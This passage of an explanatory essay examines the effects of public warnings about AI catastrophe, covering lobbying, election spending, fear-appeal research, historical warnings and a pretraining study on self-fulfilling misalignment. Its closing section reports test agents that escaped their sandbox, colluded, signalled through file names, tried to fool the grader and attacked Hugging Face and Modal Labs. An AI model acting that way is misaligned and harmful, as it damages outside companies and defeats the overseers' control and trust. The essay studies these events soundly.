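Anthropic did seek regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk, but Anthropic said, after lawmakers amended it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A month before Sacks's post, Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

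It is much less clear that these laws would shut out startups. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the strictest duties in SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic was supporting rules that would apply to itself and its largest rivals. Sacks has a better argument about the number of state laws, because a startup may struggle to follow many different laws, even modest ones, while a large company can hire more lawyers. Limits on openly released models would also help Anthropic, because it sells access to closed models.

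Sacks's least supported claim is that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He would need evidence that its leaders privately think the risk is smaller than they say, and what we know of their conduct weakly suggests that they don't. As a venture capitalist, Sacks also had an interest in startups, but that doesn't refute his argument any more than Anthropic's interest refutes Clark's.

Companies that play down the risk also have interests. In June 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks while closing their models to public scrutiny, and Meta was playing down those risks while opening its models, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023). Each company's view of the danger suited its business, though either view could still be correct. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2023),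 described the debate as partly a contest over power and resources.

### Money in the 2026 elections

If AI companies thought that warnings would win them rules that protect them, we would expect them to have spent money electing politicians who take the warnings seriously. Anthropic did, but much of the industry's money went to the other side.

Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started in August 2025, wants federal rules to replace state ones, a policy the industry favors. Meta set up a separate fund partly to counter state regulation. Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who want stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into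 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic (half of the total) |
| Spending on the elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Favored candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

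Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bills, won with Public First's help. Leading the Future had a better overall record, but many of its candidates were in safe seats, so that record is not a sign that voters preferred its policies.

Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry has a single plan to win regulation through fear. He is president of OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. After Bores lost, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. OpenAI's leaders and staff evidently disagreed about what the company's warnings implied for politics.

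The label "regulatory capture" also fits Leading the Future. An industry that gets one light federal rule in place of many state laws has shaped the rules to suit itself, and it can do this without frightening anyone. Leading the Future also has an easier task than Public First, because a federal law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, while opponents need to stop it only once. Critics who worry about company influence therefore have reason to examine both networks.

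Advocacy groups outside the companies also have funders and interests. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) says the campaign for tougher rules has a transparency problem of its own. Musk gave $10 million to launch the Future of Life Institute's work in 2015, and his foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in funding in 2021, according to Techdirt. He signed the institute's pause letter in March 2023 and founded xAI, a rival to OpenAI, the same year. A suspicious reader could see the proposed pause as a chance for him to catch up, but most of the other signers had no AI company to promote.

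Groups that depend on donations from people who fear AI have some reason to sustain that fear, just as groups that depend on AI investors have reason to reassure the public. Knowing who paid for a claim about a bill doesn't settle whether the claim is true, so readers still have to check it against the bill itself.

### Did fear help to start the race?

In another version of the charge, the warners were sincere, and their fear led them to build what they were afraid of. This conflicts with the claim that warnings are a sales trick, because someone who starts a company out of fear of AI is not inventing that fear to sell its products.

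Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the risk he worried about most this century. Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to the journalist James Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025).

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave other people a new worry. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They and others announced OpenAI that December. Altman has since said Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start it.

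Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was developing AI safely. In their 2026 letter to investors, they wrote that they had founded it "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Like OpenAI's founders, who had been worried about Google, they responded to their worries about an AI company by starting a competitor.

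The founders had a serious reason for building models themselves. Researchers can't study how an advanced model deceives people without an advanced model. Vox, for example, described an experiment in which Hubinger planned to give a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard training would remove the deception. But researchers don't necessarily need to own the company that sells the model if other developers will give them access.

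Competition has since made caution harder. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Coxon and Hubinger were most worried about AI improving AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities might outpace safety.

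All this might have happened without any warnings. Revenue like Anthropic's would attract even competitors who had never heard of Yudkowsky. In 2023, Meta was building large models while its AI leaders called fears of existential risk "ridiculous." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 as a better way to translate languages. Someone would very likely have turned such a useful invention into a profitable chatbot.

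But the profits came late. In 2010 few investors wanted to fund an attempt at human-level AI, so an introduction to a willing one mattered more than it would today. OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of Google, also launched the product that showed everyone else how much money there was to make. Early warnings may therefore have started the race some years sooner, even if it would have happened without them. That matters if alignment research needed those years. But the same warnings also persuaded some people to take up alignment research, and there is no way to test which effect was larger.

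A worried researcher still has to choose between joining a relatively careful company and trying to slow everyone down. Hinton, who described this choice to Channel 4 News, favors slowing down. He is glad that Anthropic at least talks about safety, but he is not convinced by its argument that it must press on in case China gets there first. Even the least careful company can believe that a less careful rival would otherwise win. The argument works only if the company making it really is safer than the rival it displaces, and if joining the race doesn't make everyone else hurry.

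## What do frightening messages do to those who take them in?

Musk and Altman could respond to their fear of AI by founding a company. Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone can do very little about it, and some critics of such warnings worry that these people will lose hope.

Pinker made this argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in a newspaper essay adapted from it. He asked why people who think humanity is finished would give up the convenience of fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is grim and that people should therefore concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

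The survey is weak evidence that warnings make people give up. Anyone who expects our way of life to end will agree with the first half of the statement, that the future looks grim, and people can look after their families and still vote or protest. The survey also didn't test whether warnings had caused anyone's gloom.

Pinker also argued that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He feared that people would worry less about climate change and nuclear war if they also worried about hostile robots, partly because people judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they can picture it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against this. Headlines about extinction generally didn't make readers less concerned about AI's immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask about climate change or nuclear war.

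His best examples concern governments. Fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to be a myth, set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of Iraq. In both cases a government did something dangerous because it feared an enemy. A warning about AI could do similar harm by setting off a race, though this is less likely if the person giving it adds that nobody could control the result.

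Steven Pinker complained that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of a "drumbeat of doom". In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Phil Torres, who has written two books on such dangers, pointed out that Bostrom had warned against wallowing in gloom and that Tegmark and others had written about "existential hope". These examples show that some writers thought about their readers, but they aren't evidence of how those readers felt.

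Torres had a stronger case in asking for data. Pinker had borrowed the idea of "collapse anxiety" from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook. It is the fear that civilization may fall apart and nobody can stop it, and Easterbrook thought it was a major reason Americans were not happier. Torres found no evidence for this in Easterbrook's book. Torres also reported working on the subject chiefly out of fear of catastrophe, and suggested that such fear might lead other people to recycle, vote or choose a useful degree. But people paralyzed by fear don't usually write books about it, so we would expect to hear more often from those it has motivated.

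Torres accepts that fatalism is possible, and mentions a scholar's term, the "anthropocebo effect", for pessimism that leads people to accept destruction as inevitable. Torres and Pinker therefore disagree about how often frightening messages have this effect and how often they lead people to act. Psychologists have studied that question for more than sixty years, mostly using messages about health.

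### How a fear appeal works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behavior by describing a threat. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about alcohol, summarizes one of the most widely used theories of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. People who believe both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. The others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the person who warned them is exaggerating.

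This is a problem for people who warn about AI. An ordinary reader can't align a superintelligence the way a smoker can quit smoking. The May 2023 statement on extinction included nothing for the public to do, and only AI laboratories and governments could carry out the pause letter's requests. Most readers are left with political action, such as calling a legislator, which is easy, but they may doubt that one call will make a difference.

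In the largest review of the evidence when it appeared, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 248 samples with 27,372 people in all. The messages covered subjects such as smoking, safe driving and cancer. In each study, one group saw a more frightening message than a comparison group did, and the researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. To compare studies that used different scales, Tannenbaum and colleagues used a standard measure:

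d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from each other. The average d was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group, rather than the 50 percent expected if the messages had done nothing. The effect was modest but in the intended direction.

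Some kinds of message worked better than others. The table gives the average effect for each, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

| Kind of message | Average d | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people they can act or that acting will work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Tells them neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
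| Stresses that the harm is severe and could happen to you | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Stresses only that the harm is severe | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

Messages that offered no effective response were about half as powerful as those that did, which fits the theory, but they still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. These findings count against the strong claim that a warning without a remedy drives people away. The comparison doesn't prove that adding a remedy to a particular warning would double its effect, because the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, such as the subject or the audience.

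Making a message more frightening may not help. In 21 samples whose researchers had tested at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The average difference was −0.05, but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, and results in single samples ranged from −2.58 to 1.06. It is therefore uncertain whether someone who says that AI will kill everyone persuades more people than someone who says it could cause a terrible disaster. (This is no reason for either of them to say something they don't believe.)

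Psychologists still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say these messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Among health organizations, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Researchers often measure what people think or intend, and less often what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and both groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

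### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than smoking or tetanus, because nobody can escape the danger by changing only their own behavior. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways to encourage people to act on climate change. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to produce negative emotions.

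Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page a participant completed, up to eight pages.

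The gloomy message increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percent compared with the control group, more than any of the other ten methods. The 94 percent credible interval, which has a 94 percent chance of containing the true effect, was 9.8 to 14.6 percent. But people who read the gloomy message completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group did.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which is close to what Pinker feared. They also give a more ordinary explanation. The methods that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, and five other methods appeared to increase tree planting. About half of participants completed all eight pages, so the task could not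 measure any extra effort from them.

The message's effects also varied with people's belief in climate change. It reduced support for climate policies among those whose belief was low to moderate (up to about 65 on a scale of 100), though even skeptics became more willing to share the fact. The average belief among all participants was about 86, so most already agreed with the message.

This is a bad sign for people who warn about AI, because fewer people are probably convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe than that the climate is changing. A frightening message might lose support among the people it needs to persuade. But climate skeptics have often rejected the warnings for years, sometimes out of political loyalty, whereas many people have barely thought about AI catastrophe and may be easier to persuade.

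A widely shared warning may have little effect on what people do. Coxon's post got 142 million views, but we can't tell from that how many people called a legislator afterwards. But in the climate study, people who were more willing to share also tended to plant more trees, so we shouldn't assume that sharing replaces harder work.

### What warnings about AI do to people

There is less evidence on warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's alarming headlines made ordinary readers slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause existential harm, at least for a few minutes. Field's short texts had no detectable effect on experts.

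*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people before and after a longer and more realistic kind of message, a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The researchers asked how large the risk was, how confident people were in their answers, and how high a priority reducing it should be, and they compared people who already knew the subject with people who didn't. This kind of survey can show whether an audience changed its mind in one evening. But the audience for a talk about extinction is self-selected, and people may answer differently afterwards partly because they can guess what the speaker would like to hear.

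Opinion polls include people who would never go to such a talk. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 American survey that found widespread support for slowing down and regulating various kinds of AI development. The researchers had added these questions because of the political debate earlier that year, when the pause letter appeared, so they had no earlier answers to compare. The warnings may have created this support, or it may have already existed.

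The hostility to AI in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 is also hard to attribute to warnings about extinction, because by then voters had heard about layoffs, deepfakes and electricity bills too. To separate these causes, a pollster could show a warning about extinction to half of a random sample, then ask everyone whether they support particular laws, such as compulsory safety tests or a temporary halt to training. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

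The warnings' effect on people's mental health is even harder to determine. When Pinker wrote in 2018, polls suggested that between a quarter and a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. The more recent figure in Billet's research is about a third. If the questions were similar, years of prominent warnings about AI have not greatly increased the share of people who expect this. But such polls could miss a large increase in distress among a small group, such as students who read about AI every day.

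People sometimes change their lives because of the warnings. Some went into alignment research, others founded AI companies, and Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs. Someone might also drop out of university, stop saving for retirement or decide not to have children. Some of these choices could be reasonable if the danger is real and near, but if it isn't, people will have given up a great deal because of a mistake. To find out how common such choices are, researchers would need to follow the same people for years. They would also need a comparison group with similar anxieties and incomes, since people who are already unhappy may pay more attention to bad news.

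Pinker remarks that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". He is right that distress doesn't make a warning false. But Torres replies that people's feelings matter most when the risks are real, because someone then has to persuade them to act. A doctor giving a patient bad news faces a similar problem. She shouldn't hide the diagnosis, but she can say how certain it is and what the patient can do next.

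### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, discussed the attack on his podcast within about a week. He said the attacker supported PauseAI's mission, had joined its online chat group and had posted about 30 messages there. He recalled one message to the effect that there was not much anyone could do and that the writer might take matters into their own hands. Other members replied that this was not what the group did. Shapira also said that somebody later fired a gun at or near the house. He called both acts "extremely unacceptable".

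Some critics blamed people who warn about AI, particularly Yudkowsky. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he had called for international treaties to stop the development of the most powerful AI, and said governments might have to enforce them with airstrikes on data centers that broke the rules. The investor Marc Andreessen took the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. Steven Balik, a short seller and writer whom Shapira invited to argue the other side, said Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and labeled him an "esoterrorist".

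Shapira replied that Yudkowsky was writing about how governments should enforce a treaty. Someone who wants the police to arrest drunk drivers isn't asking their neighbors to smash cars, and Yudkowsky's proposal likewise gave nobody permission to attack an executive at home. Shapira also objected that calling someone an "esoterrorist" is inflammatory. If heated language leads unstable people to violence, that applies to the critics' language too.

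But a person can misunderstand a message or draw a conclusion that its author would reject. Someone who believes that everyone will soon die, and that no lawful protest can prevent it, might decide that violence is justified. The message Shapira remembered fits this explanation. Fear-appeal theory predicts instead that people who see no effective response will avoid the subject.

We can't tell from one attack whether warnings made it more likely. Balik mentioned other sources of anger, including data centers and AI companies that talk about their products as if they were magic. Suppose the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 20 percent without warnings about extinction and 40 percent with them. Someone who initially thought the warnings were as likely to have this effect as not should, after one attack, think it twice as likely that they have it as that they don't, which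 is a reason for concern but far from proof.

The attacker's membership in the chat group is more specific evidence because it suggests that fear of AI had something to do with the attack. It doesn't show whether the group influenced the attacker or whether the attacker was already planning violence and went looking for people with similar fears. The dates of the messages and anything the attacker wrote about their reasons would help settle this. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the same person would have attacked someone else over a different grievance.

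The attack is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous. John Brown killed people in his campaign against slavery, and slavery was still wrong. But the attack does give people who warn about AI a practical reason to be careful, because even a small chance of getting somebody killed is serious, and they could reduce it with little effort. They can say plainly that violence is wrong and that burning one executive's house would not stop his company or its rivals. They can also suggest something lawful to do, which would probably make their warnings more persuasive.

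### Language models trained on the warnings

AI systems also take in the warnings. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, including novels about murderous computers, research papers about deceptive AI and arguments about extinction. If a user tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it will tend to produce whatever the training text makes likely for such a character. Some researchers therefore worry that describing AI as treacherous could make it a little more treacherous. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

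In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of the same model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The first version learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portraits of other intelligent nonhuman characters. They replaced the filtered text, about 9 percent of the main training text, with more of what remained. The other two versions learned from ordinary text with about 1 percent artificial documents mixed in, such as invented news stories, lectures and science fiction. In one version's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's, they behaved well.

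The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

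| Training text | Situations in the documents | Situations kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence for the worry. With most discussion of AI filtered out, the model chose the misaligned action much less often, even in the situations the researchers had held out. But the filter removed news, films and technical papers as well as warnings of catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the warnings.

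Adding stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent in situations like those in the documents and made no difference in others. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent may mean only that this model had no preference. The researchers also added about 5 billion tokens, or one percent of the main training text. That is roughly 38,000 books of 100,000 words each. One more book or open letter about extinction would make almost no difference to a training set of that size.

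Before releasing their models, companies also train them further to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training, the one that had learned from stories of misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model exposed early to bad behavior may be easier to correct later. But they also found that adding stories of misaligned AI near the end of the initial training could make a model more misaligned even after the further training.

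The stories of well-behaved AI had a more lasting effect. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the stories also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results may not apply to the most capable models. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their further training was also simpler than what leading companies use. Most importantly, they asked models to choose between two written answers, and a model that picks the harmless answer on a test might still behave badly when it can use tools and work alone for hours.

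If the effect occurs in larger models, people don't have to stop warning each other to prevent it. AI companies choose their training text and can add examples of good behavior without deleting the bad. Many of the stories that worked well described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so they discussed the danger too. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be useful for some texts, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to tell when somebody is watching. Researchers can publish those details for human readers and ask companies to leave them out of the training data.

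## What have public warnings achieved?

A warning that upsets people may still be worth giving if it leads someone to prevent a disaster. It is hard to tell afterwards whether it did, because when people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked, or there may never have been any danger.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People took effective precautions | No disaster | No disaster |
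| People did nothing | Disaster | No disaster |

Three of the four outcomes look the same, and people remember some outcomes better than others. The warnings before the *Challenger* launch are famous because managers ignored them and seven astronauts died. Ignored false alarms leave little record because they harm nobody and give people little reason to write about them.

We can judge a warning better by asking what people did after hearing it, whether they did it because of the warning, and what would have happened otherwise. The last question is about events that never took place, but we now have good evidence on it for some older warnings.

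### Four older warnings

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Rowland called publicly for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while manufacturers said the theory was unproven. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

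The warning clearly caused the first restrictions, because nobody had yet observed any damage. The ozone hole later made a treaty more urgent. Molina and Rowland had not predicted the hole, but their theory gave scientists an explanation to test right away. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The simulation could be wrong, but it used chemistry that researchers had already checked in the real atmosphere, so there is a strong case that the warning prevented a catastrophe.

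The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager warned about this in a 1993 *Computerworld* article headlined "Doomsday 2000". Repairs are commonly estimated to have cost $300 billion or more worldwide, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Engineers could confirm that the Y2K fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail. Companies would have found some of it without de Jager's warnings, since machines were already rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000. But Italy and several other countries that spent far less on repairs also had few serious failures. They probably relied less on old software, and they benefited from repairs that American software makers had already made, so the comparison exaggerates how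 much the bigger spenders wasted. It still suggests that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. That is reasonable for payroll software, but people who warn about AI doubt that it would work for a system that had escaped human control.

Biologists gave a different kind of warning in July 1974. Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar and replaced the halt with safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments continued without harm.

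The effect of Berg's letter is easy to trace because the people who signed it were among those who had to stop work. Probably nothing terrible would have happened without it, and James Watson, one of the signers, came to regret it. But the halt lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. Genetic engineering then flourished, so public alarm doesn't always ruin a technology in the way critics say it ruined nuclear power.

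The best-known failed warning is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968). Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh and Ethiopia killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended its forecasts as scenarios and said it had been too optimistic.

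Some governments acted on fear of overpopulation. Under Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, Indian officials sterilized about eight million people in one year, 1976–77, many by force or by threatening to withhold pay or housing. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 and enforced it partly through compulsory abortions and sterilizations. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced that policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned about Western population forecasts on a trip to Europe.

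It is uncertain how much of this Ehrlich caused. India had run a family-planning program since the 1950s, and Song drew on other people's work. But Ehrlich had written that the United States should have helped India carry out a proposal to sterilize every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". The coercion did enormous harm, and the famine he predicted would probably have been avoided without it, because plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug had been developing more productive wheat since the 1940s. A mistaken warning about AI could do similar harm if it persuaded governments to take sweeping powers, so anyone who asks for such powers should say who would hold them and how they would end.

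### What false alarms can tell us

Some people infer from cases like Ehrlich's that the warnings about AI are false too. One version of this argument, nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse", is that people once thought coffee was dangerous and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine. (Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought people were spreading sedition in them.)

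A single example can't support this conclusion, because everyone already knew that some warnings are false. Someone on the other side could mention tobacco or leaded gasoline, which people worried about too little. People who warn about AI sometimes make the same mistake. Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts are right when they say that perpetual motion is impossible.

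A better version would list past warnings of harm to a whole society, without choosing them for how they turned out, and work out what share were right. That share would be a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a new warning is right. The count would have to include warnings of disasters that people prevented by acting in time, as they seem to have done with ozone. If 10 out of 100 warnings ended in disaster and people prevented disaster in another 20 cases, then 30 percent of the warnings were right.

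The answer would also depend on which warnings are on the list. A list of warnings about new technologies would leave out Ehrlich, who was writing about food. No list could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. The failure of every past prophecy of extinction is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly about a new danger.

Even a good count of past false alarms would only be a starting point. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient goes by how common a disease is, but she relies on that less once she has test results. Past false alarms are a good reply to someone who worries about AI only because other people do, but not to someone who points to what AI systems have already done.

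### Safety institutes and state laws

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that his government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In the speech he quoted the statement on extinction risk published five months earlier, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The United States announced a similar institute within a week.

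Sunak's speech is unusually good evidence that a warning had an effect, because a head of government repeated the warning while explaining his plans. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so Britain might have created a new AI body even without the warnings, but it would probably have paid less attention to whether people could lose control of AI.

Both governments later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump "eliminated" his predecessor's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". A warning can therefore lead to a policy that the next administration reverses.

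California's law has lasted longer. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its affiliate co-sponsored the 2024 bill. Newsom vetoed that bill after AI companies lobbied against it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and the legislature cited their report when it passed SB 53 in 2025. In the law's findings, legislators mentioned the concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing these risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state.

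The warnings evidently helped to cause this law, since some of the same people wrote the warnings and worked on the legislation. It is less clear what the law has prevented, because a company that publishes a safety plan may only be describing what it would have done anyway. New York adopted its own frontier law in December 2025, and Illinois has one too. These laws are weaker evidence of the warnings' influence, because a state can copy another state's law without thinking much about extinction. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she said it built on California's. The same month, according to the White House, Trump signed an order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that results from different state laws.

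### The Hugging Face break-in

The first institutes and California's law came before the most serious known incident in which AI agents acted against their developer's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the test, which used ExploitGym, a set of problems about exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, gained extra privileges, and reached a machine with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports that the attack lasted four days and that the agents also targeted another company, Modal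 Labs.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the test problems were impossible, so the agents looked for ways to cheat and tried to fool the program that graded them. They communicated partly through file names, and Singal quotes one in which an agent asked another to accept "permadeath" for the sake of the group. OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it.

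OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked, whereas OpenAI had emphasized that they were searching for solutions. On either account, the agents broke into another company's computers to do better on a test.

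The investigation had serious limits. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been hacking through systems for two months, but OpenAI let METR investigate only the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying, but were not confident they would have caught it.

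Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that there might not be another warning shot before it was too late. She saw the evidence more closely than almost anyone, so her alarm deserves some weight. But nobody knows how to measure progress towards a takeover, and the rest could be much harder.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

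On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered more than 1,200 signatures. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi noted with approval that they also avoided spelling out the danger of extinction, which allowed people with different views of the risk to sign.

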